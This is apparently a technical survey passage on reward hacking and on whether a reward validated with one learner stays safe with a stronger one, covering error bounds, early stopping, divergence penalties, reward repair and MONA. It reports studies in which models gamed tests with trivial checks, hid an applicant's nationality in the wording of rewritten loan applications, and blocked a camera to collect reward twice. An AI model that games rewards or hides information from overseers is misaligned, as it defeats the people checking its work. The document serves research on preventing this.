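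The no-harm requirement is not enough by itself. A constant reward meets it with any learner that follows the exact policy gradient, because the policy never changes. A designer must therefore also require that some available learner reaches c. The full claim is that the reward works with at least one named learner and does no harm with any learner in a stated class.

Outside best-of-n selection, learners do not fall on a single scale, which makes the class harder to choose. Reach and skill can affect hacking in opposite ways, so a designer has to state limits for several properties, such as training length and the initial policies allowed.

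Designers also cannot test every learner in a large class, so a claim about all of them needs a proof. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* provides one for a related problem, in which the reward is correct but the model of the environment is not. Let δ be the largest error in the model's transition probabilities, measured by total variation distance, and let all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The model and the true environment cannot disagree about two policies by more than ε in both directions if

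1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ)

With δ = 0.0001 and ε = 1, the right side is 100, so the guarantee holds for any discount factor below 0.99. It covers every set of policies and therefore every learner, however strong. But it holds only if the weight on the distant future is limited, and it allows reversals smaller than ε.

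## What a verdict from one learner says about a more capable one

Suppose a reward r has passed with a learner L₁, and a designer wants to train a more capable learner, L₂, on it. The pass alone implies nothing about L₂, because L₁'s score depends only on the policy L₁ acquired, and L₂ may find policies for which r is wrong.

In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) kept learned rewards fixed and varied how hard a robot planner searched against them. In one simulated task, an arm has to open a drawer. At every step, the planner takes a plan from a policy that imitates demonstrations, makes 256 noisy copies of it, and scores the next 20 steps of each copy with the reward. It then averages the copies, weighting each in proportion to exp(score/λ), and carries out the first action of the average. A small λ puts almost all the weight on the best-scoring plan, so the planner searches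 much harder at λ = 0.01 than at λ = 3.

| Task | Source of the reward | True return, λ = 3 | True return, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 300 human comparisons | 851 | 216 |
| Open a drawer | 500 synthetic comparisons | 707 | 504 |
| Open a drawer | 2,000 synthetic comparisons | 899 | 948 |
| Slide a plate | 500 synthetic comparisons | 950 | 436 |
| Slide a plate | 2,000 synthetic comparisons | 977 | 319 |
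| HalfCheetah | 2,000 crowd comparisons | 480 | 262 |
| HalfCheetah | true reward | 884 | 980 |

With the reward from human comparisons, gentle search opened the drawer in all 20 runs and hard search in none. Yet this reward predicted 97% of held-out comparisons correctly, the best result in the study. The failure under hard search seems to come from the 55 pairs that the person could not tell apart. When the researchers ordered all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they ordered only the other 245 pairs by true return, hard search never opened it.

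A failure may not carry over to a more capable learner either. An early checkpoint of OLMo-2 learned almost nothing from a reward for correct answers, but the same reward worked well with a much later checkpoint.

The proxy return helps to interpret a failure. If L₁ ended with low proxy and true returns, it may have been too weak, and L₂ is worth trying. If the proxy return was high and the true return low, r has an error that L₁ could already exploit, and L₂ probably can too. This rule is not reliable, though. With the human-labeled drawer reward, hard search lowered both the proxy return for the whole episode and the true return, and the remedy was less search. Bakshi and Bose suggest that the planner kept choosing plans that looked good at the time but did not hold up once it replanned.

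### Assumptions that would carry a pass over

Let J(π) be the true return of a policy and Ĵ(π) its proxy return, on a common scale. Suppose the two differ by at most ε for L₁'s policy π₁ and for every policy L₂ can reach. Suppose also that L₂'s policy π₂ earns at least as much proxy return as π₁. Then

J(π₂) ≥ Ĵ(π₂) − ε ≥ Ĵ(π₁) − ε ≥ J(π₁) − 2ε

If L₁ scored 0.80 and ε is 0.03, L₂ will score at least 0.74. The designer can check the second assumption by comparing proxy returns after training. The first is much harder to check because it covers policies nobody has seen yet.

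One way around this is to limit how far L₂ moves from its initial policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* shows that if the reward's error on single outputs always lies in an interval of width M, the average error can change by at most M√(d/2), where d is the KL divergence from the initial policy. A designer can estimate d from samples, and the starting error by having people score some of the initial policy's outputs. But the bound soon becomes useless as d grows. With M = 1, it allows a change of 0.1 at d = 0.02 and a change of 1, the full width of the interval, at d = 2.

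Distance from the initial policy is also a poor guide to which of two learners is more exposed to a proxy's errors. In the paper's counterexample, the initial policy gives each of three worthless outputs a probability of 1/3, and the proxy wrongly gives the second a reward of 1. One learner can move to probabilities of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, a divergence of 0.280. Another can only move to 0.333, 0.4 and 0.267, a divergence of 0.013. The second learner moves much less but produces the overrated output more often. If L₂ can reach every policy that L₁ can, its worst possible error is at least as large as L₁'s, but this doesn't determine which errors either will find.

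Bakshi and Bose derive a sharper condition from the plans the planner considers. Let σ be the standard deviation of the reward's error across these plans, and let s be the square root of the χ² divergence between the planner's weights and equal weights. The true gain from search differs from the gain according to the learned reward by at most σs. An error that is the same for every plan does no harm, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

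Choosing the best of 256 plans gives s ≈ 16. If the scores are normally distributed, the best one is about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean. The bound therefore guarantees a gain only if the error's spread is below about 2.8/16, or 18%, of the scores' spread. This requires a correlation of about 0.98 or higher between learned and true returns. If the search is gentle enough, any positive correlation guarantees some gain. The bound can therefore guarantee a gain for a weak optimizer but not for a strong one using the same reward.

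To check the correlation, someone has to compare pairs of the planner's own plans, because accuracy on other data can be misleading. One drawer reward correctly predicted 88% of held-out comparisons, but its correlation with the true return across the planner's plans was 0.07. A reward for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, had a correlation of 0.08 on single steps of the labeled data and 0.66 on the planner's plans. The guarantee also covers only the choice of plan at each step. Searching harder leads the robot into new states, where the reward often ranks plans less accurately.

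### Why more capability can both help and hurt

Sorg and colleagues expected agents to need less help from tuned rewards as they approached the unbounded case. The experiments on reward hacking suggest that stronger agents find more of a reward's errors. Both can be true because they concern different parts of the loss. If π* is the best policy for the designer's objective, the loss from using π instead is

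J(π*) − J(π) = [ Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π) ] + [ J(π*) − Ĵ(π*) ] + [ Ĵ(π) − J(π) ]

The first bracket is how far the learner's proxy return falls below that of π*. The second is how much the proxy undervalues π*, and the third is how much it overvalues the learner's policy.

With a faithful reward, the last two brackets are 0, leaving only the shortfall, which shrinks to 0 as the learner improves. Shaping reduces the shortfall for a learner that cannot do so alone, so it doesn't help an ideal optimizer. With a flawed reward, a stronger learner still reduces the first bracket, which can even become negative, but it may do this by finding policies that make the third bracket large.

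Both effects appeared in HalfCheetah, where harder search raised the true return from 884 to 980 when optimizing the true reward, but lowered it from 480 to 262 when optimizing the learned one. A reward designed to help a weak learner, such as Sorg's recency bonus, can also be an error for a strong one.

An agent can become stronger in one respect without approaching the unbounded case. On Hopper, searching harder lowered the return from 575 to 396, even with the true reward. The planner looked only 20 steps ahead, so it gave high scores to some plans that would later make the robot fall.

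### Stopping early

If a reward works up to some level of optimization, a designer can make that level part of the specification. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a stopping point from the geometry of visit counts. They measure how much the proxy and the true reward disagree by the angle θ between the directions in which each increases fastest.

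The visit counts of all possible policies fill a region with flat faces. Training starts inside the region and moves in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true return if θ, the angle between the proxy and the true reward, is below 90°. When training reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face, at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. The true reward's direction can then be as much as θ + φ away from the direction of training, and once this sum exceeds 90°, further training may lower the true return. The rule is therefore to stop when the proxy return gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its steepest possible rate. For θ = 30°, training stops when the rate falls below half the steepest possible rate.

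In small simulated environments, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but on average it lost 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule stops training as soon as the return could fall under any true reward within angle θ of the proxy, even if the actual return would keep rising. The guarantee holds whichever algorithm produced the policies, so it would carry over to a stronger learner trained under the same rule. However, if the designer underestimates θ, the guarantee fails and the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

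Other methods monitor training for a decline directly. *EvalStop* (2026) ends a training job after several consecutive declines on a separate evaluation and keeps the best checkpoint. In a simulator, it stopped 1.5% of healthy runs too early. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stops when a detector finds signs of reward hacking. On Llama2-7B, GPT-4 judged that this worked better than a KL penalty with the same kind of reward model. These methods need evidence other than the proxy reward, because the true reward can start to fall while the proxy is still rising. Choosing the best checkpoint also optimizes for the evaluation, so the final test needs data that wasn't used to make that choice.

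### Penalizing distance from the initial policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and require only that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation ρ over the states and actions this policy visits. They call it reward hacking when optimizing such a proxy gives a lower true return than the base policy. Let G be the gain in proxy return over the base policy and χ² the divergence between the two policies' visit counts. With each reward measured in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

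true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [ G − √(1 − ρ²) × √χ² ]

Suppose ρ = 0.8 and G = 0.5. If √χ² is 0.6, the true gain is at least (0.5 − 0.36)/0.8 = 0.175. If √χ² is 1, the bracket is negative and the formula no longer guarantees a gain. The formula has no term for the learner, so it applies to L₂ as well as L₁ once someone has measured ρ, G and the divergence.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned the bound into a training method that subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the proxy return. They compared it with the penalty usually used for language models, which is based on the KL divergence between action probabilities. The table shows median true rewards, with those for traffic and glucose in thousands.

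| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visit counts | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

In the glucose task, giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the action probabilities, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on visit counts detects this change. A chatbot that gives a single answer has no later states, so penalties on action probabilities and on visit counts differ only in whether they use KL or χ². These figures use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward for each method. A designer who lacks the true reward could not select it this way.

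The correlation condition can also catch errors close to the initial policy. In another example from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, the proxy gives a reward of 0.9 to a worthless output that the initial policy produces half the time. Even a learner restricted to a narrow family of policies fell from a true reward of 0.31 to 0.04. Based on the example's figures, the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the initial policy is about −0.43, so Laidlaw's condition would have excluded this proxy before training.

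*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trains policies against the worst true reward that has the stated correlation with the proxy. Its bound is somewhat tighter, guaranteeing a gain of 0.20 in the first example above instead of 0.175. Its policies also had better worst-case returns than those trained with Laidlaw's method in five environments. Neither bound covers actions that the base policy never takes, whose true reward could be anything. A more capable learner is more likely to find such actions.

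*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that KL penalties can also fail when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than exponentially as x grows. Suppose the initial policy's chance of producing an output with a proxy reward above x is 1/x². A new policy copies it, except that one output in a thousand has a proxy reward above 10,000. This raises the average proxy reward by about 10 or more, at a KL divergence of only about 0.01. If instead one output in 100,000 has a proxy reward above a million, the average rises by at least as much, and the divergence is only about 0.00015. Since nearly all outputs stay the same in both cases, the true reward hardly improves.

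Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty can raise the true reward without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is itself light-tailed and has no upper limit. They tested open reward models and found mostly light tails. For one of them, a search for high-scoring text found nothing that a policy could exploit with little KL divergence. Using the best result 1% of the time would require 13.35 units of KL divergence for a gain of about 0.02. However, they expect real errors to depend on the true reward, so the favorable theorem may not apply.

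*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with a Rényi divergence, which limits the influence of extreme rewards and rules out unlimited proxy gains under stated conditions on the tails. But ruling out unlimited gains does not prevent reward hacking. A pass-or-fail checker also rules them out, because its reward cannot exceed 1, yet the models that learned to write "python" exploited such a checker.

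The strength of the KL penalty also matters. In *ARMOR* (2026), training stagnated when the penalty was very strong. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a penalty limits the damage from a flawed reward but does not repair the reward, and notes that some recent large-scale training omits the KL term. A reward that passed with a penalty therefore needs a new test before it is used without the penalty.

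### Refitting or repairing the reward

A designer can also give each learner its own reward. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) blends a primary reward, which defines success, with a designer's hints. An inner loop trains a policy on the blend using a specified algorithm, and an outer loop adjusts the blend and the discount factor to improve the policy's score on the primary reward. If the hints mislead the algorithm, the outer loop can reduce their weight to 0.

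The fitted reward can correct a fault in the algorithm. Many policy gradient methods omit the factor γᵗ that appears in the exact gradient of the discounted return. Gupta and colleagues prove that a suitable reward and discount factor can restore the exact update. The same reward could mislead an algorithm that already includes the factor. Potential-based shaping cannot make this correction, because it leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged.

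In Devidze's method, an expert observes the learner's current policy during training and designs the next reward to suit it, so learners with different initial policies can receive different rewards. The expert must already know the optimal policy and its values. Refitting rewards in general requires a trusted way to score the results, and a good result is stronger evidence for the fitting procedure than for any one reward it produced.

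Repair keeps the original proxy and corrects the errors that training exposes. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, a person compares behavior from a policy trained on the current reward with behavior from a reference policy. The method uses these comparisons to learn a correction that is added to the proxy. It favors small corrections where the proxy already matched the person's ranking. Where the rankings differed, it favors lowering the reward for the worse behavior over raising it for the better one. After each correction, it trains a new policy and repeats the process. On benchmarks from Pan and colleagues, this matched or beat the alternatives and needed substantially fewer comparisons to reach good policies.

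Bakshi and Bose found a similar benefit from labeling the planner's own behavior. Taking half of their 500 drawer comparisons from the planner's episodes raised the true return under hard search from 504 to 834. When they also penalized disagreement among five rewards, the return reached 975, about the same as with 2,000 ordinary comparisons. But these comparisons cover only the behavior of the planners that produced them. A stronger learner may find errors elsewhere, so collection has to continue as the learner changes.

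### Shortening the horizon

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) limits what the learner can exploit by shortening the period over which it optimizes reward. Each action earns credit only for its immediate reward, as with γ = 0. On Jueng's grid, this left the agent unable to find the goal, so MONA adds an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The agent can then follow long plans if the overseer approves of their steps, but training does not favor an early action for making a later reward easier to get.

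In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary RL taught it to write correct but trivial tests, followed by poor code that passed. Under MONA, which gives the first step no credit for reward from the second, the model earned less reward but wrote better code. In a second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided on them. Ordinary RL taught it to hide the nationality in the tone of the rewritten application, and MONA prevented this. Both methods used the same rewards, so the difference in behavior came from the learner.

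The third experiment used a grid in which an agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then collect the reward twice. Reward hacking became more likely as the horizon grew. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirmed the contrast between ordinary RL, which led to hacking in 91.5% of cases, and MONA with perfect approval, which led to none. With approval from a learned model, the best version also avoided hacking but did what the designer intended in only 11.9% of cases, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval.

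MONA gives the learner less access to the reward's errors but makes it more dependent on the reward for help. It does not prevent single-step exploits, such as code that stores the expected test outputs, and a more capable model may be better at finding these. The approval also must not depend on actual outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on how a frozen copy of the model would finish the task, the model learned to pass nationality to that copy. Finally, MONA may prevent a very capable agent from discovering a good plan if the overseer cannot see its merit and so cannot approve it.

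### Testing with a stronger learner

Designers can check a reward for errors by testing it with a stronger learner than the one they plan to use. For a planner or best-of-n selection, this only requires searching harder. Bakshi and Bose tested a planner based on the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples new plans around the best ones found so far. This planner was their strongest optimizer when given the true reward. With a learned reward on the plate task, it scored 68 and never succeeded, whereas the standard planner scored 436 under hard search and succeeded in 15 of 20 runs. Testing with the stronger planner would have exposed the reward's errors much more clearly.

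On HalfCheetah, however, the stronger planner scored 423 and the standard one 262, though the stronger planner used an average of five rewards, which may have helped. So a stronger learner is not always a harsher test. It may earn the reward by doing the intended task where a weaker one would exploit a flaw, or, as Beigi and colleagues suggest, its safety behavior may keep it from using exploits it understands. The true reward can also fall and then recover as optimization increases, so the test should cover several levels, including the one planned for use. The test also needs a trustworthy measure of the true reward and an environment where a successful exploit does no damage.

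### What to record with a verdict

A verdict becomes reusable if its report describes the learner closely enough for someone else to judge how L₂ differs from it.

| What to record | How it helps with a new learner |
|---|---|
| Environment, designer's objective and pass mark | Shows whether the new question is the same |
| Algorithm, network, discount factor, horizon and other settings | Shows which changes need a new test |
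| Initial policy, with its true score and a sample of its outputs | Shows which behavior the reward could reinforce |
| Training steps or number of samples, and any stopping rule or penalty | Gives the level of optimization the reward has survived |
| Proxy and true returns throughout training, for every run | Helps to separate weak learning from exploitation, and luck from a real effect |
| Distance from the initial policy, and the reward's accuracy on the final policy's own behavior | Supplies the quantities that the transfer bounds need |
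| Learners used to tune or repair the reward | Warns that the reward may suit them especially well |
| Strongest learner tested, and the first one that failed | Marks the edge of the evidence |

A short record for the drawer reward learned from 300 human comparisons might list a pass with 256 samples per step, a 20-step horizon and λ = 3, where the planner opened the drawer in all 20 runs, and failures in every run at λ = 0.1 and below. Someone whose planner uses λ = 1 would then know that the reward still needs a test at that setting.
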